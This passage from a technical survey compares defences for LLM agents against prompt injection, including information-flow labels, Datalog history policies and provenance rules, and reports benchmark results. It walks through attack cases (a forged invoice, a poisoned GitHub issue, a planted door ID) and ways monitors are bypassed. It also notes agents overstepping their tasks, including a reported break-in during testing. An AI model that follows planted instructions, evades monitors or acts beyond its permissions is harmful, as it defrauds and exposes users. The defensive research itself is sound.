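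Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. Depending on the model, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents with no policy. On the Toolathlon subset, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Sapien also slowed the agents down. The average task in the full Toolathlon suite took 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because writing a policy takes time.

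Of the attacks that got through, about 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning, such as whether a message the agent was allowed to send had the right content, or on instructions that the user had delegated to an untrusted source. In a much smaller group, Sapien could have expressed a tighter rule, but the model wrote a loose one. One such policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who the new recipient could be, which is nearly the mistake the fraudster in the March example needs.

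### The argument from undecidability

Shi and colleagues raise a more radical objection in the second version of their survey. They claim that static permissions cannot govern agents at all, because nobody can decide in advance what an agent will do.

The argument uses the halting problem, which is that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Shi and colleagues define an agent as safe if it will never generate a sequence of actions that violates its permissions, whatever input it receives. Suppose a perfect verifier could decide whether any given agent is safe. Take an arbitrary program M with input w, and build an agent instructed to ignore everything else, simulate M on w and, if M stops, delete the root directory, which its permissions forbid. The agent is unsafe exactly when M stops. The verifier would therefore solve the halting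 problem, so no such verifier can exist.

As a result about verifying idealized agents, this is fine. But it doesn't follow that static permissions fail. A reference monitor has no need to predict whether the agent will try to delete the directory. It waits for the request and refuses it:

| | What the agent does | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| M stops | Requests the deletion | Refuses |
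| M never stops | Never requests it | Nothing |

The directory stays intact whether or not M halts, so nobody has to find out which happens. Operating systems already enforce file permissions this way on conventional, deterministic programs, which are also subject to the halting problem. If undecidability ruled out static permissions for agents, it would rule them out for nearly all software.

Shi and colleagues extend the argument to permissions that depend on the current context. They say a harmless command that lists files may be the first step towards deleting them, so a check on that command would have to predict the rest of the run. Again, the monitor can allow the listing and refuse the deletion if the agent attempts it. Shi and colleagues add that no algorithm can decide in general whether an input changes the agent's intended behaviour. That is a problem for filters that try to recognize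 planted text, but a permission check doesn't have to recognize it.

The reply is weaker when every step is permitted and the harm comes from combining them. In the GitHub attack, the agent had permission to read private repositories and to open a public pull request. A policy that depends on earlier steps, as Sapien's can, may catch some of these cases, but someone has to write the restriction.

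Another part of the objection still holds, and it doesn't depend on computability. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that can use its permission to read email either to summarize meeting notes or to extract password reset links. A rule about who may read email can't distinguish these uses because both require the same permission. The fraudulent payment is another example, at least until someone writes a rule about the account number. More specific rules reduce the number of permitted actions an attacker can exploit, but an agent that can do useful work will usually have some left.

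### Harm without an untrusted source

Rules about sources have the opposite weakness, since they may not prevent harm when an agent oversteps its task without being misled. Tiffany and colleagues mention a web-browsing agent that hit a "not found" error, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. Sharma and Grossman imagine an agent that is asked to find room in a calendar and makes room by deleting existing events. Neither case needs an attacker or a false statement from a stranger. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. METR describes out-of-scope actions that it does not attribute to planted content. Limits on scope address this kind of harm.

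The payment agent could make a similar mistake by reading 4,200 euros in a verified purchase order and requesting a payment of 42,000 euros. Every source behind the request would be trustworthy, but the ordinary limit of 10,000 euros would still stop the payment.

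## The case for trust labels that follow the data

A Cedar rule can require an account number to come from the user or the supplier register, but other software has to fill in the list of sources. Supporters of information-flow control want the system around the model to fill it in by computing a trust label for every piece of data as the agent works. The model never has to give its reasons for a payment. If a stranger's email is in the model's context, the system has a record of it because the system put it there.

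*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, explains that unsafe behaviour can come from what influenced an action, even when nothing in the action's content looks wrong. It links current agent defences to work going back to Dorothy Denning in 1976.

### Denning's lattice and the low watermark

Denning's paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the mathematics. A lattice is a set of labels with an order and a rule for combining any two of them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use the smallest useful one for trust, with the labels T (trusted) and U (untrusted). The order is T ⊑ U, which means that trusted data may flow into untrusted data but not the other way round. The combining rule is called the join:

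```
T ⊔ T = T
T ⊔ U = U
U ⊔ U = U
```

Anything made from several inputs gets the join of their labels, so one untrusted input is enough to make the result untrusted. (U is the higher label in this order, but it is more natural to speak of a label falling to U, because trust falls.)

Biba's ban on reading less trusted data would stop a trusted payment agent from ever opening an outside email. The low-watermark rule is more practical because it allows the reading but lowers the reader's label to that of the least trusted thing it has read. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies this rule to agents, so that when a model reads untrusted data, its privileges drop to those of the data's source.

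Here is the calculation for the March invoice, if the agent looks up the register first:

| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the agent to pay the invoice | T | T |
| Register returns account …4417 | T | T ⊔ T = T |
| Mailbox returns the invoice email | U | T ⊔ U = U |
| Model writes `pay(Acme, …4417, 4200)` | U | U |

The payment call is untrusted because the model wrote it with the email in its context. This is so even though the account number came from the register, because the system can't determine which parts of the context the model used. If the agent had read the email before querying the register, even the register's result would be untrusted under Costa and colleagues' scheme, because a tool result inherits the label of the call that requested it.

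Trust labels that follow the data close two gaps in R1 to R3. In the GitHub attack, the planted issue lowers the context's label at the first step, so the pull request is untrusted no matter what the later plan cites. Similarly, a saved note that Acme has a new account is still untrusted when the agent uses it days later, as long as the storage keeps labels.

### FIDES and its two rules

Costa and colleagues built their scheme into FIDES, an agent system from Microsoft. FIDES labels messages, tool calls, arguments and tool results. A result can have one label or a separate label for each field. The user's request and the developer's instructions are trusted by default.

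Each label also has a confidentiality part, which lists who may read the data. When FIDES combines two documents, it keeps only the readers they have in common. If Ana and Ben may read one report and Ben and Cara may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

Before a tool call runs, FIDES can check two rules:

```
trusted action:   label(call) ⊔ label(arg 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(arg n) = T
permitted flow:   every recipient is an allowed reader of the data
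```

The trusted-action rule applies to consequential calls, such as payments, and the permitted-flow rule applies to calls that send data somewhere. The permitted-flow rule doesn't stop a prompt injection, but it limits what the attacker can gain. An agent misled by the planted GitHub issue could not copy a private repository into a public pull request, because the public is not on the repository's list of readers.

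Costa and colleagues combined the rules in two ways in their tests. The permissive combination allows a call that satisfies either rule. An agent that has read outside email may still send a message to people entitled to see its contents, and an agent with a trusted context may send data to someone new, on the assumption that the user wants this. The restrictive combination requires a call to satisfy both rules, and they used it for only one tool, which adds participants to a calendar event.

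Payments had to satisfy only the trusted-action rule, in a weaker form that checks the call's label but not the labels of its arguments. Ignoring the argument labels is a serious omission when the threat is invoice fraud.

The formal guarantee is also incomplete, because it covers data the agent passes along directly but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tool calls. Costa and colleagues consider the stronger property, non-interference, too restrictive for practical use.

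### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The main objection is that a trust label can only fall, so one outside email leaves the agent untrusted for the rest of the task. Costa and colleagues' own results support this objection. When they added labels and rules to a basic agent running on GPT-4o, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

FIDES avoids much of this loss by isolating untrusted text, an approach based on Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern from 2023. If a tool result would lower the label of the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. To get a fact from the text, the planner can query a second model that has no tools. The second model reads the text, and FIDES stores its answer in another untrusted variable. The planner can also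 read a variable directly, but its context then becomes untrusted.

For the March invoice, the steps could be:

```
get_supplier("Acme")                       → …4417      T, visible
search_mailbox("Acme March invoice")       → #email     U, hidden
query_llm("What is the total?", #email)    → #amount    U, hidden
pay("Acme", …4417, #amount)
```

The planner never receives the fraudster's sentence about account 9082. It writes the payment call in a trusted context, so the call, the recipient and the account are all labeled T, and only the amount is untrusted.

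But the planner might decide to ask the reading model for the account number as well, and then call `pay("Acme", #account, #amount)`. What happens next depends on which parts of the call must be trusted:

| Parts that must have label T | Account from register, amount from email | Account and amount from email |
|---|---|---|
| The call and every argument | Refuses | Refuses |
| The call only | Allows | Allows |
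| The call, the recipient and the account | Allows | Refuses |

The first row is FIDES's general rule, and the second is the weaker form that the tests used for payments. The third does what the company wants, and FIDES can enforce such a rule. Costa and colleagues give the example of a message whose text may depend on a web search but whose recipient must be trusted.

The rule in the third row improves on Cedar's check against the register by accepting a new account number that the user typed into the request, because the user is a trusted source. But it also accepts a number that the planner made up, because anything the planner writes in a trusted context gets the label T. The register check would catch that mistake.

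The fraudster could still fool the reading model into returning 9,400 euros instead of 4,200, and the only check on the amount would be the company's 10,000-euro limit. But the money would go to Acme, so the fraudster would have little reason to try.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) separates planning from reading more strictly than FIDES does. As *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, one model plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, and a second model only processes text. Planted text therefore can't add a step to the plan. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main difference between the two systems as that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return,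 whereas a FIDES planner may read a variable's contents and change its plan.

Isolation works only if the planner can choose its tool calls without reading the untrusted text. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same tool calls complete it whatever the data contain. Paying Acme's invoice into the registered account is data independent, at least if the planner can pass the amount along without reading it, but "Do what the landlord's letter asks" isn't, because the tool calls depend on the letter. By their count, 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 5% of its office tasks depend on the data.

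Isolation also protects the plan better than it protects the arguments. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this on CaMeL with a smart-home agent. The homeowner asked it to grant door access to her daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message giving a different ID, and the agent let the attacker in.

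A rule that the ID must come from a trusted source would have stopped this attack. It would also have refused the honest request, because the homeowner told the agent to get the ID from the message. This case is harder than the invoice case because there is no register to consult.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and o1, both much weaker than the models of late 2026. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

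| Model and protection | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, labels and rules only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, full FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, none | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, labels and rules only | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, full FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Hiding text let the agent complete some of the tasks it had failed under the rules, except in travel, where many tools remained available in an untrusted context and the planner often handled variables badly. The stronger model, o1, handled variables better. Many of the banking failures were intended, because the task was to read a file and follow its instructions, and the rule blocked the payment.

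With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues checked them by hand and rejected them. When they switched the rules off but kept the hidden variables, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could still open a variable and follow instructions inside it.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, and a company has no list of future attacks. They also did not count attacks that only change what the agent tells the user, such as one that makes it praise a particular destination. Progent's tests left out similar attacks, so both sets of results show little about planted falsehoods.

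FIDES has been tested twice since. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also worked on FIDES, ran it again with o3-mini and o4-mini. With o3-mini, FIDES completed 50.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 35.5% for labels and rules alone. They did not measure attacks in this test because they assumed a person would review the calls the rules flagged and stop any harmful ones.

In an independent test, Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four newer models: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed four to six tasks with its data-flow rules on and 13 to 17 with them off. Slack is a hard case for isolation because 43% of its tasks are data dependent, according to Costa and colleagues' classification.

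All four models resisted all 105 attacks even when the rules were off, both in CaMeL and in Zhou and colleagues' own system, ELBA. AgentDojo's standard attacks can therefore no longer show whether labels add any protection for models like these.

Zhou and colleagues thought the rules might still be needed because attackers adapt to defences. They simulated the worst case for ELBA by making any agent that read planted text carry out the attacker's instructions. Over 735 runs per model, 15.5% to 42.2% of attacks succeeded without the rules and none succeeded with them. The rules also reduced the number of completed tasks from 494–558 to 294–351. The simulation is better evidence for labels than FIDES's original result because the protection did not rely on the model resisting the attack. But it was run by ELBA's own developers and covers only the Slack tasks.

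### Finer labels

A second reply to the objection is that two labels are too few, because a system with only T and U treats Acme's real invoice and a stranger's forgery the same way.

A FIDES label can include the data's type. A yes-or-no answer from the reading model carries only one bit, too little to hold a planted instruction, so a policy can let the planner see the answer and still make consequential calls. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking whether any email contains a meeting request before creating a calendar event, but they left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests.

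It assumes that one bit can't do much harm, but the harm depends on the question. A false answer about whether an email contains a meeting request probably wastes an hour, but if the planner is checking whether an invoice is genuine, a false "yes" is enough for the fraud to succeed.

ELBA's labels can name the sources that influenced the data. The system keeps a current label for the running program and updates it each time the program reads something. After the program fetches a page from phony.com, its label includes phony.com, and the system blocks the program from writing to a place reserved for the user's own data. A company could use such labels to allow an agent that has read only Acme's mail to reply to Acme but not to pay anyone.

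ELBA also isolates untrusted text differently. An agent can start a sub-agent to read an email, which lowers only the sub-agent's label. The result comes back sealed, like a FIDES variable. Unlike the reading models in FIDES and CaMeL, which have no tools, the sub-agent keeps its tools and can use them wherever its lowered label permits. With its rules on, ELBA completed eight to ten of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. The two systems' policies were not identical, which may explain some of the difference.

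ELBA's agents act by writing programs in Haskell, a language whose compiler checks the type of every value before a program runs. This allows a rule about sources that needs no running label. A payment library could declare:

```
pay :: Supplier -> RegisteredAccount -> Amount -> PayIO ()
```

If only the register lookup can create a `RegisteredAccount`, a program that tries to pay an account number copied from an email or invented by the model won't compile. Blocking invented numbers also fixes the drawback of the label rule for payments. This approach resembles Hardy's capabilities, since having the value authorizes its use.

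Zhou and colleagues tested the technique on bibliographies, using a type that only a lookup in the publication database DBLP could create. None of the 925 citations had a wrong author, year or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier). An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

#### Labels on tools instead of data

Labels for every value take work, and Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, needs far fewer. It is a form of ABAC that gives fixed attributes to tools, agents and databases. While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of which of them have passed information to which, and it refuses a call that would complete a forbidden path. One of its rules, slightly simplified, is:

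```
deny  tool A → … → tool B
when  A.object = EXTERNAL and A.integrity = UNFILTERED
      and B.action is WRITE or EXECUTE
      and B.sensitivity is MODERATE or HIGH
```

On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. But SEAgent gives a mailbox tool a single integrity attribute that applies to every email. If the company marked its mailbox as external and unfiltered, SEAgent would block both the legitimate and the fraudulent payment once the agent had read the invoice.

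To stop such blocks from piling up, SEAgent clears the agent's context and the graph after each round of conversation. If a later request needs something from an earlier round, a separate model retrieves it and SEAgent adds its origin back to the graph.

Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's false alarms on a different set of tasks, API-Bank. SEAgent wrongly blocked about 5% of the tasks that involved three or more tools, and none of the simpler ones. There were two false alarms, both after the agent had used Wikipedia, and they suggest marking Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent these false alarms, but it would also remove the protection against malicious text on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

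As the Wikipedia case illustrates, even fine-grained labels help only if someone assigns them correctly and doesn't relax them whenever they get in the way. FIDES and CaMeL also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trustworthy, so neither would stop an attacker who had tampered with a tool.

### Endorsement

Some tasks require the planner to read untrusted text and then act on it. For these tasks, someone or something has to raise the trust label, which is called endorsement.

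Kolluri and colleagues added endorsement to FIDES in a system called Prudentia, which also plans its work to need fewer approvals. Before opening an untrusted variable, the planner can ask the user to endorse its contents. If the user agrees, the variable's label changes to T and the planner can read the text without lowering its own label. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving all ten calls.

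Endorsing a whole email is a much more consequential decision than approving one payment. If the finance employee endorses the fraudster's email because the invoice looks right, the sentence about the new account becomes trusted too. The planner can then pay account 9082 even though the rule requires a trusted account. If the employee had been asked to approve the payment instead, they would at least have seen the account number. Endorsing only the amount would be safer, and the payment needs nothing else from the email.

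Endorsement also depends on people reading what they approve. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, where users who see frequent prompts learn to click without looking. They suggest showing the data's label and origin in the prompt, since an attacker cannot alter the labels, but leave the design to future work. In their experiments, they counted how often the agent would need a person and assumed that the person would approve, so we don't know how well real users would spot a bad email.

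Software can endorse data too. Costa and colleagues mention upgrading a document from U to T after a prompt-injection detector has passed it, though they caution that relying on such detectors could weaken the guarantees. This would work poorly against invoice fraud, because the fraudster's email contains no instruction for the detector to find. A match with the company's purchase order would be a better reason to trust the amount, and the rest of the email would stay untrusted.

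## The case for rules over the recorded history of a task

A trust label reduces everything an agent has read to one mark. After the agent opens the invoice email, its context has the label U, even if the agent also checked the supplier register and a manager approved the payment. If the monitor kept a record of these events, a policy could take them into account.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, argue that many policies for agents need a record of what happened earlier in the task. One of their examples is a coding agent that may publish its changes only if a security scan has passed since the last edit. A trust label can't express this rule because it doesn't record the order of events. Even ELBA's labels, which name the data's sources, don't record that order.

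### The March invoice in Datalog

Datalog is a logic language originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog program consists of facts and rules, and an engine applies the rules until it can derive nothing new. The facts below describe the honest payment, where `message_3` is the model output that contains the payment call:

```
untrusted(email_1).
high_risk(pay_1).
depends_on(message_3, request_1).
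depends_on(message_3, register_1).
depends_on(message_3, email_1).
depends_on(pay_1, message_3).
pays(pay_1, acme, 4417).
registered(acme, 4417).
```

The company's policy might be:

```
influenced_by(X, Y) :- depends_on(X, Y).
influenced_by(X, Z) :- depends_on(X, Y), influenced_by(Y, Z).

confirmed(A) :- pays(A, Supplier, Account), registered(Supplier, Account).

deny(A) :- high_risk(A), influenced_by(A, S), untrusted(S), not confirmed(A).
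```

The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capitalized names are variables. The second rule is recursive (it uses `influenced_by` in its own definition), so it can follow a chain of any length from the payment back to the email. The last rule blocks a high-risk action that an untrusted source influenced, unless the supplier register confirms the account.

In the attack, the only fact that changes is the payment itself, which becomes `pays(pay_1, acme, 9082)`. The engine derives the following:

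| Statement | Honest invoice | Changed bank details |
|---|---|---|
| `influenced_by(message_3, email_1)` | True | True |
| `influenced_by(pay_1, email_1)` | True | True |
| `confirmed(pay_1)` | True | Not derivable |
| `deny(pay_1)` | Not derivable | True |

Datalog treats a statement as false if the engine can't derive it, so `not confirmed(pay_1)` holds in the attack and the monitor refuses the payment. Nothing denies the honest payment, which goes ahead if the company's ordinary limits allow it.

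Without the exception for confirmed accounts, the policy would refuse both payments, just as R1 and the low-watermark rule do. The exception makes the same comparison as the Cedar rule that checked the account against the register, but the comparison matters only when an untrusted source contributed to the payment. Suppose Acme changes banks, and the user types the new account number and the amount into the request. If the agent reads no outside email, the Datalog policy allows the payment, while the Cedar rule refuses it until staff update the register.

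If the agent does read an outside email, the company needs a second way to confirm an account:

```
confirmed(A) :- pays(A, Supplier, Account), user_request(R), mentions(R, Account).
```

This flexibility has a cost. When the history contains no untrusted source, the policy also allows an account number that the model made up.

### FORGE

Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, evaluates Datalog policies while an agent runs. Code wrapped around the agent's model calls, tool calls and web requests records each event and the earlier events that fed into it, and FORGE stores these as a graph. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE suspends it until the graph includes everything that led up to it. FORGE then combines facts about the action, the requester's verified identity and the history, and passes them to Soufflé, a Datalog engine. A denial overrides a permission, and a default applies if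 the engine derives neither. If FORGE blocks the action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can try something else.

FORGE records every model message as depending on the whole conversation so far, so for a single agent its graph is no more precise than a label on the context. The graph helps more when several agents work at once, because an agent that received nothing from the agent reading email stays untainted.

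Datalog suits these policies because recursion lets a short rule cover chains of any length, and evaluation always terminates. Termination matters because the action has to wait for a verdict. In the invoice policy, for example, a history of *n* events can produce at most *n*² `influenced_by` facts, so the engine must eventually stop deriving new ones. For a fixed policy, the work grows only polynomially with the number of facts. Stratified Datalog also prevents a statement from depending on its own negation, so every set of facts has exactly one result.

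Before using a policy, administrators can also check it for contradictions and redundant rules, or ask when it would block a given action. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that these analyses are not always complete for recursive policies.

FORGE weakens some of these advantages by letting rules call outside functions, including a language model. In one demonstration, a rule calls a model to check whether a reply about someone's availability reveals private reasons, such as a medical appointment. The model's answer may be wrong, even though the Datalog engine applies the rule to it correctly.

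#### The information-flow case study

Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini an email tool and files with four levels of secrecy. In the attack, the user asked for a summary of a company's conflicts of interest. The relevant file contained a fake system update telling the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor. One of the policies used this rule, in which variables are lower-case:

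```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

`Tainted` and `HasSecret` spread recursively along the dependencies. This rule would also stop the GitHub attack, because the pull request is public, the planted issue is untrusted and the private repositories are secret.

Over five trials, the agent tried six times to send an outside email, and FORGE blocked every attempt. FORGE also prevented any leak in five trials each of two other configurations, which used security clearances instead of taint. An agent with only a prompt against leaking data sent the merger plans in all five trials. Every configuration completed the harmless task every time.

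The study ran only five trials per configuration. Zero leaks in five independent trials would, on their own, be compatible with a true leak rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. Repeating the same attack would probably add little, since FORGE applies the same rule every time. The bigger weakness is that the study tested only one attack and one harmless task, which was to send an internal report to an internal recipient. It therefore doesn't show how often the rule would block legitimate work with outside documents.

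#### Checking individual arguments

A larger test on AgentDojo does measure this cost. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to compare two policies on an agent running on GPT-4o. The first reproduces FIDES's rules and refuses consequential calls once untrusted content is in the context. The second checks individual arguments. Its rule for destinations is close to the payment policy above and, in the same notation, looks roughly like this:

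```
deny(A) :- sends_out(A), influenced_by(A, S), untrusted(S),
           destination(A, D), not anchored(D).

anchored(D) :- user_request(R), mentions(R, D).
anchored(D) :- on_trusted_list(D).
```

Once untrusted content has influenced an outgoing action, the action's destination must appear in the user's request or in a trusted list. This rule would allow account 4417, which is a known destination, and reject account 9082.

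The table gives averages over five rounds of 97 tasks and 949 attacks. In every row, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

| Added protection | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool list for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with FIDES's rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
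| FORGE with argument rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

AgentDojo counted some attacks as successful even though FORGE had blocked them. Without those, the attack success rates were 0.3% under FIDES's rules and 0.2% under the argument rules. The argument rules let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks with about the same security. But this isn't a comparison with the full FIDES system, because the test agent couldn't keep untrusted text in hidden variables.

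The name "anchored" also overstates what the argument rules check about provenance. `mentions` only checks that the same value appears in the user's request, not that the agent got it from there. As written, the rule also accepts any known destination, so a dishonest supplier in the register could divert Acme's payment to its own account. The payment policy above avoids this by matching the account to the supplier.

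More specific rules also bring back Hardy's problem of growing lists of conditions. A request to delete the largest file doesn't name the file, so Palumbo and colleagues wrote a rule that finds the largest file in the listing and allows only that deletion. After the deletion, a new listing would make the next file the largest, and the agent could delete that too, so they added another rule. No rule covered hotel prices, and without the repeated requests, three attacks got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris.

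Enforcing rules can still help an agent finish its work. On simulated customer-service tasks, average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. Most of the gain came from tasks where FORGE blocked an action. These policies mainly enforced business rules, such as who can cancel a booking, so the result is evidence for checking the history rather than for distrusting sources.

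FORGE guarantees that an action won't run if the policy denies it. The guarantee depends on intercepting every relevant action and recording the facts faithfully. It doesn't cover mistakes in the policy, which are likely when a language model translates the policy from ordinary English. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline's rules five times, and only two of the resulting policies did as well as the handwritten one in 15 simulated conversations.

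### Agenra and the origin of an argument

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) has a policy language whose rules can refer to where a tool's argument came from. Agenra stores each tool result under a handle, which the agent passes to later tools. The monitor uses the handle to look up the stored value and the call that produced it.

Their main example is an agent that must send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. One rule requires the email's body to come from a tool called Sanitize, which selects the public fields:

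```
origin report_body {via: Send argument: body producer: Sanitize}
```

The same text from another tool would fail. A version for the March invoice could be:

```
origin supplier_account {via: Pay argument: account producer: GetSupplierAccount}
```

If `GetSupplierAccount` reads the number from the register, the honest payment passes and the fraudulent one fails. An account number that the model made up also fails, because no lookup produced it. The rule even rejects the correct number if the agent copied it from the email, whereas FORGE's matching rule would accept that number.

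This kind of rule checks only the last tool in the chain. In the report example, the agent could satisfy the rule by running Sanitize on an attacker's text and sending the result. Shivakumar and colleagues show that a second origin rule, requiring Sanitize's own input to come from the report, prevents this. In the payment example, a fraudster in the register could trick the agent into looking up the wrong supplier. Agenra can prevent this with a rule that fixes in advance which lookup supplies the account.

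Agenra also attaches trust and secrecy labels to values. The application registers each source with a label and gives each tool a transfer rule that sets the label of its output. Usually the output inherits the combined label of its inputs, but the Sanitize tool may mark its output Public. Agenra doesn't check that Sanitize removes the private fields.

Usage limits are another reason to keep a history. The agent could pay Acme's invoice twice, and both payments would pass every check on where the information came from. Agenra can limit the agent to one payment, and a failed attempt counts toward that limit because the money may have been sent anyway.

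These limits make policies hard to change safely. Suppose a policy lists a single-use permission to delete B and then one to delete A, and Agenra uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, and the agent can no longer delete B, though it can delete A again. Agenra can certify that a change preserves every workflow the old policy allowed. On 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that didn't.

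Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the core of Agenra in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The proofs cover the functions that match calls to permissions and update the monitor's state, as well as the certificates for policy changes. They assume that calls run one at a time. The translation from Python, the labels on sources and the behaviour of the tools still have to be trusted. Shivakumar and colleagues point out that if someone tampers with the directory that holds Alice's address, the report can go to the wrong person even though the monitor follows its rule correctly.

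### Tether and the effects of a command

A log of tool calls can miss what happens inside a call. If an agent runs a script that copies an account number from a saved email into a notes file, the log may contain only the command that started the script. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that work through the command line.

Tether first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It traces the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into a small set of actions, such as copying or uploading a file. It also holds back network requests until the policy allows them. If the policy allows the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files.

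Tether keeps a current label for each file and for the agent's context instead of querying a log. A copy of a file gets the original's label, so the label survives any number of copies. Sistla and colleagues argue that monitors that query event histories follow data over only a limited number of steps and miss flows that nobody logged. Recursive rules can follow data over any number of steps, but they can't recover an event missing from the log.

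One of Tether's rules protects trusted files from untrusted data:

```
rule restrict_untrusted_copy : on copy(src, dest)
  if (Taint ⊔ σ[src, content]).I ⊑ σ[dest, content].I
     ∨ σ[dest, content].C ⊑ Internal
  then allow else deny "untrusted copy"
```

`Taint` is the label of the context, and `σ` gives the label of a file. The `I` part of a label records trust, and the `C` part records secrecy. If the supplier register were a trusted file, the agent couldn't copy an outside invoice over it at the secrecy level Sensitive, but the second condition would allow the copy if the register's level were only Internal. So a file's protection from untrusted data depends partly on how secret it is, which an administrator could easily overlook.

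Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that their test policy has seven safety properties over runs of any length. For example, if the agent starts without any data labeled Secret, such data can never enter its context. But these proofs are about Tether's translated actions, so if the tracing misses an action, they cover a different sequence of events from the one that took place.

During Tether's development, Sistla and colleagues had another model try to get around it in ten test tasks, and 40% of attacks succeeded against an early version. The gaps they found included hard links, which give one file several names. After repairs, no attacks succeeded against the third version.

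On two benchmarks of programming and system administration, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues excluded runs with background processes or database operations that Tether couldn't trace. They also excluded attacks that can't be detected without understanding content, such as malicious code in a file the agent may edit. They refined the policy using benchmark runs, so it might cause more false alarms on new tasks.

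### Constraint solving and answer sets

*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea with a solver for logical constraints. A language model first turns the task description into a structured list of data, actions and obligations. Ordinary software converts the list into a graph, and the solver checks whether a proposed action would send protected data to a forbidden place. If it would, the solver returns the data's path as a counterexample.

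Zhang and colleagues prove that this check is sound for a given graph. The proof doesn't cover the language model that supplies the graph's contents. In one failure, the model missed a project's rules about testing and exports, so the solver had nothing to enforce and allowed a forbidden action.

FAVA made the correct decision in 90.5% of 801 cases and stopped 98.9% of the forbidden ones, but it blocked 69 of the 163 harmless cases. On OpenAgentSafety, one of its test sets, it got 84.4% right, the same as a keyword filter that blocked everything. FAVA's overall accuracy is high largely because most of the cases were forbidden.

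Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, use answer set programming, a relative of Datalog that also derives conclusions from facts and rules. One of their example rules rejects a tool that can both run shell commands and access the network:

```
deny(Tool) :- capability(Tool, shell_exec), network_access(Tool).
```

ToolGuardian's facts mostly describe what tools do, based on their documentation, behaviour and source code. These facts would help against a malicious payment tool but not against a false invoice passed to a legitimate one. At its best setting, ToolGuardian classified 88% of 16 tools correctly. It also made the right decision in all 20 test scenarios that involved using tools, including some in which the steps were dangerous only in combination.

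A conventional program and a language model also got all 20 right when given the same facts and complete instructions. The test therefore doesn't show that answer set programming makes better decisions, although its decisions are easier to audit than a language model's. Removing the rules about combinations of steps made the results much worse, which suggests that the content of the policy mattered more than the language it was written in.

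### Events outside the record

A serious objection to history-based rules is that the record is complete only if every relevant channel passes through the monitor. FORGE covers tool calls and common software for web requests, but code that opens a raw network connection can bypass it. In the AgentDojo tests, FORGE also didn't check the agent's final answer to the user. In the tests with repeated requests, every attack that actually succeeded against the two FORGE policies did so by making the agent recommend the attacker's hotel in that answer.

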